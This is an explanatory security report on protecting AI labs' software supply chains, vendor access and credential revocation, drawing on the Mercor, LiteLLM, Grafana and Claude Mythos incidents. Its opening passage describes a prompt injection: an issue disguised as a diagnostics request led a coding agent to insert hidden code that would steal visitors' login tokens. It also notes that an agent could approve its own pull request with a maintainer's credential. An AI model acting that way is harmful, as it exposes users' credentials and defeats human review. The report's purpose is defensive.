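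Human approval is the last barrier. When Copilot's agent opens a pull request, GitHub by default doesn't run the project's workflows until a person approves them, and the developer who assigned the task can't supply a required review. But the reviewer has to recognise a harmful change, and one of the attacks Microsoft observed targeted this step. An agent working on a copy of a large documentation project could search files, read them and open pull requests. An issue disguised as a request for diagnostic features led it to insert hidden code into a page. If a maintainer of the real project had merged a change like that, the page would have sent visitors' login tokens to the attacker.

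People also tire of approving commands on laptops, where an agent may ask before running each one. Anthropic said in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut such prompts by 84% in its own use, which suggests that its engineers had been approving many harmless commands. Claude Code now has an automatic mode in which a classifier, instead of the user, blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic found that this classifier would have stopped two of the three main intrusions in its September assessment. That makes it useful as a second check but too unreliable to be the only safeguard between an agent and a package registry.

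The approval needs a credential the agent can't use. If an agent runs on a laptop where a maintainer is logged in to GitHub, it may be able to open a pull request under its own name and approve it with the maintainer's login. GitHub's records would then show an ordinary human review. Requiring the maintainer to touch a hardware key for each release prevents this, provided the agent can't publish by another route, such as an old upload token in a settings file.

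## Control contractors' and data vendors' access

Hidden text can trick a coding agent into leaking a credential, but people can also give access away on purpose. AI labs rely on many people they don't employ, who often work through outside firms.

### What outside firms do for a lab

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits professionals to write and grade training material for AI labs. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes one recruit, Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. Kozak's team of 40 contractors writes tasks based on fictional cases, such as drafting a pupil's social history from interview notes and a medical report. Another team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information. Kozak thinks hundreds of people work on the project.

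Someone in Kozak's position needs the fictional case file and a page to type in, and a reviewer also needs the model's answers. Other firms need much more access.

| Kind of firm | What it does | Access it needs | Confidential material it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Writes and grades training examples | A work page for one project | Grading rules, answers from unreleased models |
| Evaluator | Tests models, often before release | The model itself | What an unreleased model can do and how it fails |
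| Staffing agency | Supplies people to work in the lab's teams | Accounts for code and chat | Whatever the team can open |
| Infrastructure supplier | Runs servers, networks or hosted tools | Administrator rights over what it runs | Stored data, sometimes including model weights |

An evaluator may need a more dangerous version of a model than customers get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude models ran in an outside firm's environment with their cyber safeguards deliberately turned off.

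A data vendor learns how a lab trains its models, even if its access looks modest. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies among the things a theft from Mercor could expose. Mercor's clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so one theft could affect several competitors. In November, The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reported that Mercor was also seeking Chinese model developers as clients.

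### The Mercor breach

Mercor used LiteLLM, the AI gateway whose malicious March releases stole credentials. According to Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, Mercor confirmed on 31 March 2026 that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, becoming the first organisation to officially acknowledge a breach in the campaign.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June to people whose data was stolen, reports that the malware let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder downloaded data. Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked" the activity, but its dates allow for up to seven days of access. The letter wrongly calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool. Mercor might have confused it with the Trivy scanner, but the start date of 24 March fits the LiteLLM releases.

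In an update published the same day, Mercor (2026) said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and no employees did. It said the impact on customer information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Mercor did not say how many experts or customers were affected.

The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed a much larger theft of up to four terabytes, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Published samples appeared to include Slack messages, ticketing data and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The claimed total consists of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident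 tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports that the gang claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. The Next Web presents the four terabytes as Mercor's finding, but neither of Mercor's June statements gives a volume.

The table separates what Mercor or LiteLLM has confirmed from what others have reported.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Attackers published LiteLLM versions that stole credentials | Confirmed by LiteLLM |
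| The malware gave an intruder access to Mercor's systems | Confirmed by Mercor |
| The intruder logged in with a stolen credential for Tailscale, a private-network service | Reported, not confirmed |
| The intruder downloaded personal data | Confirmed by Mercor |
| Lapsus$ obtained four terabytes | Claimed by Lapsus$, with samples |
| The data included clients' training methods | Reported as possible; Mercor calls the effect on customers very limited |

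The third step matters most to a defender, but it has the weakest evidence. Nobody has published a login record that would show whether the intruder used a Tailscale login. If the intruder did, a credential on one machine gave access to a private network, and device checks on that network might have stopped the attack.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. In July, Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* cited Bloomberg's report that OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers. Mercor said in its June update that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has since ended the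 relationship after a security review.

Workers and job applicants had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). In one of the most detailed, summarised by ComplianceHub, Lisa Gill alleges that Mercor lacked multi-factor authentication, didn't limit who could open personal information and didn't rotate passwords. Gill proposes a class of more than 40,000 people. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Mercor says it strongly disputes the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

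### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave nearly 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group then found the model using details from the Mercor breach. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that these details included the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models, which the group used to guess the new model's online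 location.

Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The person also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It told CBS News that it had found no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

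Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry by early December. The vendor's name and the date the group lost access aren't public. On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) relayed in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group could still use the model.

If Bloomberg's report is right, the group should have needed more than a correct guess to reach the model. A server can check on every request whether the account may use the model requested. That check would have blocked the contractor's login unless Anthropic had approved that person for Mythos, and it is unclear from the reports whether it had. Bloomberg's report also makes Mercor's assurance about customer information less reassuring. A review of stolen files could easily rate a naming format as harmless, yet here one reportedly helped strangers find a restricted model.

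### Make access harder to share

Expiry limits how long a thief can use a copied credential. It does little to stop a contractor who is willing to share credentials, because the contractor can log in again and get a new one. Other controls have to make sharing difficult, or at least easy to trace.

Each worker should have an account in their own name, so the lab can see who did what and remove one person without interrupting the rest. Through identity federation, a vendor's login system can confirm its workers' identities to the lab, much as GitHub does for build jobs, so the lab doesn't have to manage hundreds of passwords. But the lab then depends on the vendor to promptly remove workers who leave, and an attacker who takes over the vendor's login system can pose as any of its workers.

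Device-bound login ties an account to a particular device. The worker's computer, or a small hardware key plugged into it, holds a private key that software can't copy out. At each login the lab sends a random challenge, the device signs it, and the lab checks the signature. A friend who has only the worker's password can't produce that signature.

Signature-based login still has some gaps. Many passkeys, a common form of it, sync to the user's other devices through a cloud account, so the lab has to require the kind that stays on one device. After login, a website normally gives the browser a cookie, which is a bearer token, so the lab needs to bind the cookie to the device too. The lab should also be careful when a worker reports a lost device, because if Lapsus$ has the passports and interview videos it claims to have, an impostor could use them to persuade a help desk to register a new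 device. A worker can also let a friend use the approved computer, in person or by remote control.

Limiting people's access to what their task requires reduces what they can share. An evaluator's account could work for one named model between agreed dates, with a cap on the number of requests, and the server would refuse everything else. Kozak's account could open a single project without showing the names of other projects. Random names for unreleased models are easy to add, but they can leak too, so the server has to refuse unauthorized requests even from people who know the name.

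In an isolated environment, contractors work on a platform that the lab controls and don't receive copies of the material. For example, they might view grading rules in a remote browser window that blocks downloads, though they could still photograph the screen. Mercor's explanation for the limited effect on its customers is the best public evidence for this approach, but it comes from the breached company and is not backed by figures. The lab has to run the platform and keep it separate from its internal systems, because hundreds of outsiders will use it.

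The lab also needs to test the isolation. In the cybersecurity tests without safeguards, a misconfiguration in the outside firm's environment let the models reach the internet. Anthropic found four such evaluations, all built by the same partner, after scanning about 481 million transcripts (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Trying to reach an outside address from inside each environment before the first test would take much less work than searching the transcripts afterwards.

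Session monitoring compares a contractor's activity with the assigned work, as a lab would do for an outside tool. The Mythos group reportedly tried to avoid Anthropic's notice by asking for simple things like websites instead of offensive security work. An alert for dangerous requests would have missed that, but an alert for an evaluator who builds websites all week, or whose account is active from two cities in the same hour, would have had a better chance of catching it.

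Monitoring can also collect too much. ComplianceHub reports that plaintiffs in one of the Mercor lawsuits allege the company made contractors run software that took random screenshots, which captured banking details, medical data and other companies' source code. Other plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed such screenshots. A lab can get most of the benefit of monitoring by logging activity on its own platform, without running software on contractors' computers or storing unrelated private data.

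### A hypothetical contract with 200 workers

Suppose a lab hires a vendor for six months (182 days) and 200 of the vendor's workers need access to a model. The lab could issue one shared key or give each worker a named account with eight-hour sessions. The comparison assumes that nobody notices a problem and that each worker works 130 days.

| Event | One shared key | Eight-hour sessions for named workers |
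|---|---|---|
| Malware copies the credential on day 30 | It works for another 152 days | It works for eight hours at most |
| A worker leaves on day 60 | The worker can use the key for another 122 days | The worker can't log in once the lab closes the account |
| The lab wants to cut off one person | It has to replace the key for the other 199 | It closes one account |
| A worker shares access from the first day | A friend can use it for 4,368 hours | A friend can use it for up to 1,040 hours |
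| Someone misuses the model | The log shows the shared key | The log shows a worker's name |

Sessions cut the usable time of a stolen credential from 3,648 hours to eight, a factor of more than 450. They cut the usable time of a credential that a worker shares on purpose by a factor of only about four, because the worker can open a new session every working day. Limiting deliberate sharing further requires device binding and monitoring.

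The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. If each of the 200 workers independently has a 0.5% chance of sharing access during the contract, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. If only the 20 who need the most sensitive model can use it, the chance for that model falls to about 10%. The 0.5% is invented, and the workers may not act independently, since friends at the same vendor might well share access together. But David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, made a similar argument about Mythos, saying that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak was bound to happen.

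Named sessions take each worker only about an hour over the whole contract, at 30 seconds per login. Administering them is more work, since vendors' workers come and go and someone has to open and close accounts every week. If a lab takes three days to approve a new worker, it will probably find two people using one login.

### Contract terms

A contract can set a deadline for reporting problems to the lab and define what the lab may check, but it can't stop a worker from sharing a login.

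The vendor's duty to give notice should begin when it learns that it ran a compromised component or may have lost a credential, even without proof that data left. Mercor emailed its workers in early April to say it was investigating, but the letters listing which of their data the intruder took came on 25 June, 87 days after the intruder's access ended. Mercor says it was in regular contact with customers throughout, but not when it first told each of them. Even a few days is slow for credentials, because the group behind the LiteLLM attack began exploring victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours of confirming that the stolen secrets worked, according to a finding by the security company Wiz that Hartman relays.

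A 72-hour deadline, like the one EU privacy law sets for reporting breaches to regulators, could therefore be too late. A lab might ask for a list of the credentials at risk within 24 hours of the first suspicion and allow longer for a full account, though it will get some false alarms. Vendors may also resist putting early suspicions in writing, since plaintiffs could use them in court, so a phone call followed by a short written list may be easier to agree on.

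A lab's contract should require the vendor to name its subcontractors, get approval before adding any, and hold them to the same rules on access and notice. *Baton v. Ledger SAS* is a US lawsuit over a customer database breached in 2020. Ledger had hired Shopify to help with online sales, and Shopify had hired TaskUs to help with Ledger's customer service. The court's order describes two "rogue" TaskUs employees who conspired with an outsider to obtain Ledger's customer data. If a lab's contract covers only the vendor that signed it, subcontractors may have no duty to warn the lab.

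A change in a vendor's ownership can matter as much as a new subcontractor. In June 2025 OpenAI was phasing out its work with the data-labelling company Scale AI following Scale's deal with Meta (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). The contract should let a lab leave if a competitor buys a stake in the vendor, and should require the vendor to close accounts and return material on a fixed date. If the vendor serves rival labs, the lab can also ask for separate staff and storage, though this will raise the price.

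The lab can check these controls only if its contract entitles it to evidence. The vendor should keep login and download records for at least a year, hand over those that concern the lab within a few days of a request, and share the findings of any outside investigation. Security certificates are weaker evidence. In one Mercor lawsuit, the plaintiffs allege that Delve, a compliance company, produced at least 494 fabricated reports, with auditors' conclusions written before customers had supplied any evidence. The allegation is unproven. LiteLLM got its certifications through Delve, but Mercor wasn't a Delve customer. ComplianceHub sensibly advises buyers to read the full audit report, confirm the auditor's accreditation, and ask which controls the auditor tested and over what period.

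A lab can also check directly whether former workers still have access, by asking for the vendor's current list of workers each month, comparing it with the accounts that are still open, and trying to log in as someone who left. Deletion is much harder to verify, because a vendor can sign a statement that it has deleted the lab's files and still have copies in a backup or on a contractor's laptop. The lab does better to keep grading rules and answers from unreleased models on its own platform from the start.

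## Revoke and replace credentials after a leak

A vendor's warning that a credential has leaked helps only if the lab then revokes that credential. LiteLLM and Grafana Labs each responded to a leak in May 2026 but left one credential working. An attacker used Grafana's within three days and LiteLLM's after four and a half months.

### The procedure in order

1. Isolate every machine that ran the malicious code, but don't wipe it yet.
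2. List every credential that the machine could reach.
3. Revoke those credentials.
4. Issue replacements from a clean machine.
5. Search the logs for uses of the old credentials and for new ones that the thief created with them.
6. Try each old credential and confirm that the service refuses it.

The lab should start revoking and replacing credentials as soon as it learns that it ran a compromised component, without waiting for evidence of theft. ISA Cybersecurity's *Five Lessons Learned from the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* says that many companies (it gives no count) affected in March had not replaced any credentials when researchers named the victims five months later, because nothing had connected their secrets to the incident. It recommends rehearsing how to replace many credentials on the same day.

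Isolating a machine means cutting its network connections and sending it no more build jobs. A team that can pause a virtual machine should do so and keep a copy of its disk and memory, so investigators can see what ran. Isolation comes before replacing keys because malware that is still running will steal the new ones too. The malware in LiteLLM's October release ran every time Python started, so uninstalling the package with pip, which is itself a Python program, would run it again. IT-Administrator relays LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files from the command line, stop the background process and ideally rebuild the whole environment before replacing any keys. A team that doesn't find the files can't assume the machine is clean.

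The list should include every credential the machine could reach, whether or not a log shows it was stolen. On an AI gateway, that includes the provider keys in its database. TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* cites a first report that the October malware copied the tables holding those keys, and quotes LiteLLM's finding that the attacker wanted "upstream inference API tokens". A company that ran the bad version on its gateway server has to replace its OpenAI and Anthropic keys even if none of them was in an environment variable.

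The team should first revoke the credentials that can read or create others. Aqua replaced Trivy's credentials over several days, which may have let the thief read the new ones with an old token that still worked. Revoking a key that a live service uses will stop the service, so the team can prepare the replacement on a clean machine and make the switch within minutes. The team can immediately revoke a key that no running service needs. Some platforms also let an administrator suspend an application, which is an easier decision than deleting it because the administrator can reverse a suspension.

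The log search has to cover new users, keys, workflow files and trust policies as well as uses of the stolen credential. In the GitHub campaign of November 2026, the attacker's script tried to create lasting access of this kind. Attackers also delete records. In October, the LiteLLM attacker removed the logs of the production and staging releases about 14 minutes after the malicious package was published. The team therefore needs a copy of its build logs on a system that its GitHub accounts can't change.

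The last step, checking that the old credential is refused, takes a few minutes for each credential. The tester needs the old value and a machine where it used to work, because a refusal might otherwise come from a network restriction that doesn't apply to the attacker. Some services take a while to apply a revocation, so it's worth trying again an hour later.

### Why a new key does not shut the attacker out

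Many services let an old key and its replacement work at the same time so that programs can switch over without an outage. AWS, for example, allows a user two active access keys. Creating a new key after a leak doesn't disable the stolen one, and the thief can keep using it until the lab revokes it.

Removing a secret from public view doesn't disable it. LiteLLM overwrote the commit that exposed its master key in May, but The Hacker News published a screenshot of the key and a link to the original commit in October.

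Revoking a key may not end the sessions that a thief has already started with it. Suppose a thief uses a stolen AWS key at 09:50 to start a 12-hour session in a role, and the lab deletes the key at 10:00. The thief can keep using the role until 21:50 unless an administrator also tells AWS to refuse sessions that began before a set time.

### LiteLLM's unrevoked master key

LiteLLM published its full account of the October compromise, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, on 23 October. It replaces the first explanation, that the compromise came from tokens in logs. The timeline below follows The Hacker News' summary of that account, except for the date of the relaxed rule, which comes from IT-Administrator.

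| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM publishes a configuration file containing the master key to its Agent Platform, which runs AI agents |
| Soon after | Staff overwrite the commit and mark the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revokes the master key |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the platform and takes the GitHub token of an owner of the LiteLLM organisation |
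| 10 October, 22:11 | Workflows on throwaway branches send the attacker two maintainers' tokens, and the attacker deletes the runs within minutes |
| About 19 October | LiteLLM relaxes its rule for approving releases |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides branch protection and points the release pipeline at a lookalike repository |
| 21 October, 11:39 | The malicious version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
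| 21 October, 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 21 October, 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 21 October, 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or correcting the Docker Hub tags |

LiteLLM said the owner's token belonged to a person instead of a service account, and that nobody had narrowed its permissions. This gave a platform control over all the repositories when it only needed to propose changes in a few.

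LiteLLM had required a special account, locked to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. To ship releases and bug fixes more often for a while, the team relaxed this rule and let any two engineers start and approve a release.

The attacker had taken the engineers' tokens about nine days before this change, and no public account shows that the attacker knew it was coming. The old rule might not have stopped the release, because an organisation owner can usually change the rules on who approves a release, and the attacker had already used owner access to override branch protection. But removing the device check would have taken another step and left another record for someone to notice.

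LiteLLM's security controls were less independent than it suggested when it first said the attacker had defeated "multiple independent security controls". One owner's token was enough to get the other two tokens and override branch protection, and the two-person rule failed because the attacker held two people's tokens.

The key had also stayed live because of a clerical failure. Staff found the leak quickly and marked the key for revocation, but marking a key does not disable it. Trying the old key on 28 May, the last step of the procedure, would have shown that it still worked. A list of leaked credentials should therefore have a column for the time a login with the old value failed, and the incident should stay open until every row has an entry.

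Martin reports Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads of the release. Build systems often download the same package many times, so this is not a count of victims. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. Docker images were available for about an hour longer than the PyPI package, and they included the "latest" tag that many automated systems fetch by default. A company that checked only its Python downloads could have missed its exposure.

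### Why the hardening after March did not prevent it

On 30 October, LiteLLM published a follow-up, *What we are changing after October 21*, which discusses why its hardening after the March attack had failed to prevent this one. The facts in the earlier account largely explain the failure.

IT-Administrator reports that after March the company moved its releases to a private repository and to trusted publishing, made its Docker tags immutable, signed its images and introduced the device-locked account. These changes make it harder for malware inside a test job to publish a package. But the October attacker could already rewrite the release process when they got in, and most of these changes depend on that process being secure.

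That power came from a tool outside the release pipeline. LiteLLM opened its agent platform to public preview on 8 May, more than six weeks after the March attack, and leaked the master key 19 days later. A review limited to build jobs would probably have missed the platform, although its GitHub login could change every one of those jobs. A lab that hardens its pipeline should also list everyone and everything that can edit the pipeline, approve its releases or change its settings, and update the list when it adds an internal tool.

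The relaxed approval rule is a common kind of exception. Teams make one under pressure and intend to reverse it, but the person who would remember to do so may be away. An end date enforced by the system would help, as would alerting the security team whenever someone weakens a release rule. Neither would have protected LiteLLM, since the exception was only a few days old. Requiring a hardware key for each approval would have allowed the extra releases without relying on tokens alone.

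LiteLLM's best chance to stop the attack was probably the attacker's run on 10 October, which it had more than ten days to notice. Two workflows ran on new branches of internal repositories, sent tokens to an outside address and disappeared from the logs, all within a few minutes. In most companies, alerts for deleted workflow runs would be rare enough for someone to read each one.

### Grafana's missed credential

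Grafana's build system automatically fetched a malicious TanStack package on 11 May, and the malware stole GitHub tokens from Grafana's workflows, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack*. Grafana noticed the same day and replaced many of the tokens, but it later acknowledged that it had wrongly judged one workflow to be unaffected.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
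|---|---|
| 11 May, 19:21 | The malware first runs on Grafana's own build machines |
| 14 May, 07:21 | The attacker makes the first malicious commit, using the account "grafana-delivery-bot" |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker starts copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes an extortion demand |
| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 17:39 | Grafana confirms the compromise and declares an incident |
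| 16 May, 21:10 | Grafana finishes suspending all its GitHub Apps |
| 17 May, 23:23 | Staff confirm that they have replaced or suspended the last credential the attacker might have reached |
| 18 May, 03:08 | The freeze on non-critical code changes begins |
| 27 May | The internal investigation ends |
| 18 June | The outside investigator, Mandiant, finishes its work |

The first malicious commit came 60 hours after the malware ran, long after any GitHub App token would have expired. So if the bot was a GitHub App, the attacker probably held its private key or another long-lived secret. Grafana describes the secret only as a credential or a token.

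Grafana Labs says its data in May led it to believe that it had replaced everything. That may well be true, but it had misread the evidence about one workflow, which let the attacker copy all of its repositories. This is a good reason not to choose which credentials to replace by looking for signs of theft.

Grafana's second response shows that a full replacement was feasible. The company suspended every GitHub App within about three and a half hours of declaring the incident and dealt with the last credential about 26 hours later. At the same speed on 11 May, it would have finished early on 13 May, about 30 hours before the attacker's first commit. The comparison is a little unfair, because by 16 May the company had a ransom demand and many more people working on the problem. Still, it suggests that replacing every credential the affected machines could reach would have caused about two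 days of disruption.

Missing one credential created far more work. Grafana's engineers scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering, completed 1,500 security reviews of proposed code changes, and did another 2,300 reviews in one critical repository to look for unauthorised changes. They checked logs from Vault, GitHub, the login provider Okta, the cluster software Kubernetes, two cloud providers and individual machines. The whole engineering department spent a week on security work. Mandiant then independently reviewed the logs and found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in the production repositories behind what it ships to users.

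Most of this effort went into showing that the attacker hadn't changed anything. If a stolen credential can write to a repository, any commit made while it worked could be the attacker's, so a company can avoid a lot of checking by giving read-only access to bots that only need to read code.

Revocation also couldn't recover the copied files, which included private code, operational notes, and business contacts' names and email addresses. Grafana refused to pay the ransom, in line with FBI guidance. It has since started dividing its GitHub repositories among separate organisations, so a credential stolen from one would reach fewer of the others' files. It is moving its archived repositories into an organisation where workflows can't run.

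### When revocation does harm

Malware from the TanStack attack reportedly deleted files on an infected machine when the GitHub token it had stolen stopped working. A security team that immediately cancelled the stolen token could therefore trigger the deletion on a developer's laptop. Malware can't delete anything on a machine that is paused or switched off, so the team needs to do one of these before cancelling the token. Disconnecting the machine from the network may not be enough, since badly written malware could treat a failed connection as a revoked token.

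Waiting to isolate every machine before revoking a token gives the thief more time to use it. The wait is worth it if the team can reach the laptop within a few minutes. If the laptop's owner is asleep in another time zone and the token can publish packages, the team should probably revoke the token at once and risk losing the files on the laptop. Most of a developer's work exists in a repository or a backup, but a lab can't recall a malicious package that customers have already installed.

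Replacing an AI gateway's master key can also cause an outage. LiteLLM's *Rotating the Master Key* explains that the key an administrator logs in with also encrypts the provider keys in the gateway's database if the company hasn't set a separate encryption key, which LiteLLM calls a salt key. An administrator who changes the master key without checking for a salt key can leave every stored provider key unreadable. This guidance concerns the gateway, not the agent platform whose key leaked in May. Re-encrypting the database also doesn't protect provider keys that a thief has already read, so the company has to replace those at each provider.

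Signing certificates are the hardest credentials to revoke because the lab's customers depend on them. macOS stops users from installing apps signed with a revoked certificate, and copies they already have may stop working or updating. After the Axios incident, OpenAI issued newly signed apps but waited about 30 days to fully revoke the old certificate so that users could update.

During those 30 days, a thief with the key could still have signed software in OpenAI's name. OpenAI had found no sign of misuse and thought the theft unlikely, so the delay was reasonable. If a lab has evidence that somebody is signing malware with its key, it should be ready to revoke the certificate the same day and accept that some customers' apps will break.

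While a lab waits to revoke a leaked signing certificate, it can immediately revoke the credential that submits new apps for notarisation, because installed apps don't need it. If Apple also refuses to notarise anything new signed with the old certificate, macOS will by default block a thief's app. The lab should still search for programs that carry its signature but don't match its releases. How long it must wait depends mostly on how fast users update, so a lab whose app updates automatically can revoke the certificate sooner.

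Customers who use a key to check signatures need a reason to trust its replacement. LiteLLM replaced the key that signs its container images on 23 October, two days after an attacker had controlled its repositories. Users had little way to tell whether the new key came from the company or the attacker. A week later, on 30 October, LiteLLM reported that the commit introducing the key showed as verified on GitHub and published the key's fingerprint, a short code for checking that a copy of the key matches. On 15 November it moved to keyless signing, which leaves no stored key to replace. Users would have been uncertain for less time if LiteLLM had published the fingerprint of a spare key somewhere other than GitHub before the incident.

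### What expiry removes from the procedure

Short-lived credentials remove much of the manual work after a leak, especially replacing keys one by one, but teams still need to isolate affected systems and search the logs.

| Step | With stored keys | With credentials that expire within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Needed | Needed, because running malware can request new credentials |
| List | Every key the machine could reach | Every role the job could use, and whatever those roles could create |
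| Revoke | Each key | Only sessions that haven't expired yet |
| Reissue | Each key, in every program that uses it | Nothing, since the next job gets its own |
| Search logs | From the date of the leak until the failed login | From the theft until the last session expired |
| Confirm | Try each old key | Check the last expiry time and the trust policies |

Suppose malware runs from 14:00 to 14:20 in a build job that uses one-hour cloud credentials. It could request its last credential at 14:20, so its access ends by 15:20. If the team finds out at 16:00, it has no session left to revoke, but it still has to examine the role's activity for the 80 minutes from 14:00 to 15:20. LiteLLM's master key was public for 149 days before the company published its explanation, and any use of it in that time could have been an attacker's.

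If the leaked credential's role could create keys, users or trust policies, the team has to search the cloud account for any the attacker created, because these can keep working after the credential expires. If the job had a token for publishing packages, any package the attacker published with it also remains after the token expires. If the malware got in through a poisoned cache or a compromised dependency, the next job will run it again and expose a new credential to it, so the team has to remove the cause before restarting the pipeline.

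Expiry would have helped both companies. Even with a 90-day limit, LiteLLM's master key would have expired by 25 August, 46 days before the attacker used it. But the two missed credentials, one for an internal agent platform and one belonging to a bot, were not the kind of build secret that teams usually convert first. Signing keys, provider keys and a broker's own administrator login may also have to remain long-lived, so the lab needs a written, rehearsed procedure for doing every step by hand. A useful rehearsal is to pick one build job, replace all its secrets on an ordinary working day and record how long it takes. The team will probably find at least one key whose replacement breaks something, and will have time to fix it.

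## Judge how far an AI lab has adopted these practices

A lab that times how long it takes to replace a build job's secrets also produces evidence that an outsider can check. Most of what labs publish about their security is harder to check because it describes policies and intentions. An assessor, whether a customer, an auditor, a regulator or the lab's own board, needs measurements that would differ between a lab that had adopted these practices and one that had only announced them.

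### A checklist

| Practice | Measurement | Evidence to ask for | Answer that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep secrets out of build jobs | Share of jobs that can read no stored secret | A run of jobs the assessor picks, listing the variables, files and cloud roles each can reach | A count of secrets named in workflow files |
| Make credentials expire | Longest lifetime of any working credential, and the reason for it | Creation and expiry dates exported from each service | The average lifetime |
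| Limit reach | Number of people, bots and jobs that can publish a release, sign an app or read model weights | Permissions exported from the registry, signing service and storage | A count of people only |
| Revoke after a leak | Hours from the start of a drill until every service refuses the old credentials | A log with the time of each failed login | The time taken to issue new keys |
| Control outside tools and contractors | Share of vendors whose access the lab has tested this year | Lists of OAuth grants and vendor accounts, and attempts to log in as former workers | The share with a signed contract or a certificate |
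| Finish the rollout | Share of machines with each control switched on | Settings exported from the machines | The date the company approved the control |

An assessor should ask what share of all build jobs no longer have stored secrets, and what the share is among jobs that sign or publish. Those jobs matter most, and their share can be much lower because they are the hardest to convert. Suppose a lab has removed stored secrets from 960 of its 1,000 build jobs, or 96%. The other 40 may well be jobs that sign or publish. If they are, and the lab has 50 such jobs in all, only 20% of those jobs have no stored secrets.

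An average lifetime hides the worst credential in a similar way. A lab with 999 credentials that last an hour and one that lasts ten years has an average lifetime of less than four days. A single forgotten key was enough to start LiteLLM's October breach.

An assessor can check a sample of build jobs instead of every one. If 5% of a lab's jobs could read a stored secret, a random sample of 59 would include none of them only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). So finding none in a sample of 59 is fairly good evidence that the true share is below 5%, and finding none in 299 is equally good evidence that it is below 1%. The assessor has to draw the sample from the build system's own record of recent runs, because a list that staff write from memory will leave out the jobs they have forgotten.

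The count of identities should include any that can grant themselves access. LiteLLM's agent platform had no obvious role in releases, but it held the login of an organisation owner, who could change the release rules.

### OpenAI's unfinished rollout

OpenAI's May 2026 incident is the best-documented case of a lab that had only partly adopted these practices. After malware from the Axios attack ran in its Mac signing workflow on 31 March, OpenAI sped up work on its defences against malicious packages. It says these included further hardening of the credentials in its build pipeline, package-manager settings such as a minimum release age, and software that checks where new packages came from. OpenAI introduced the defences in phases, and two employees' devices didn't have the new settings yet when the infected TanStack packages appeared on 11 May. The malware ran on both devices. OpenAI says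 the settings would have prevented the download.

A control that covers most machines fails more often than its coverage suggests. Suppose 95% of a lab's devices have a release-age setting, and 40 employees try to install a malicious package before anyone reports it. If their devices are a random sample, the chance that at least one lacks the setting is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. At 99% coverage, it is still 33%. OpenAI hasn't published what its coverage was in May or how many devices tried to fetch a malicious version, so outsiders can't tell whether it was unlucky.

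The order of a rollout matters as much as its speed. Companies introduce settings in phases because a bad one can stop engineers working, and they usually start with volunteers. After a few days, the settings should go next to the devices of people who can reach signing keys, release settings or model weights. OpenAI hasn't said how it ordered its phases.

The other weakness was that source code repositories held signing certificates, and a release-age setting would not have fixed that. The two employees could open those repositories, so malware on their devices could too. OpenAI lists certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows in its main account and adds Android in the questions and answers below it. Its work after the Axios attack evidently didn't cover every place where signing material was stored.

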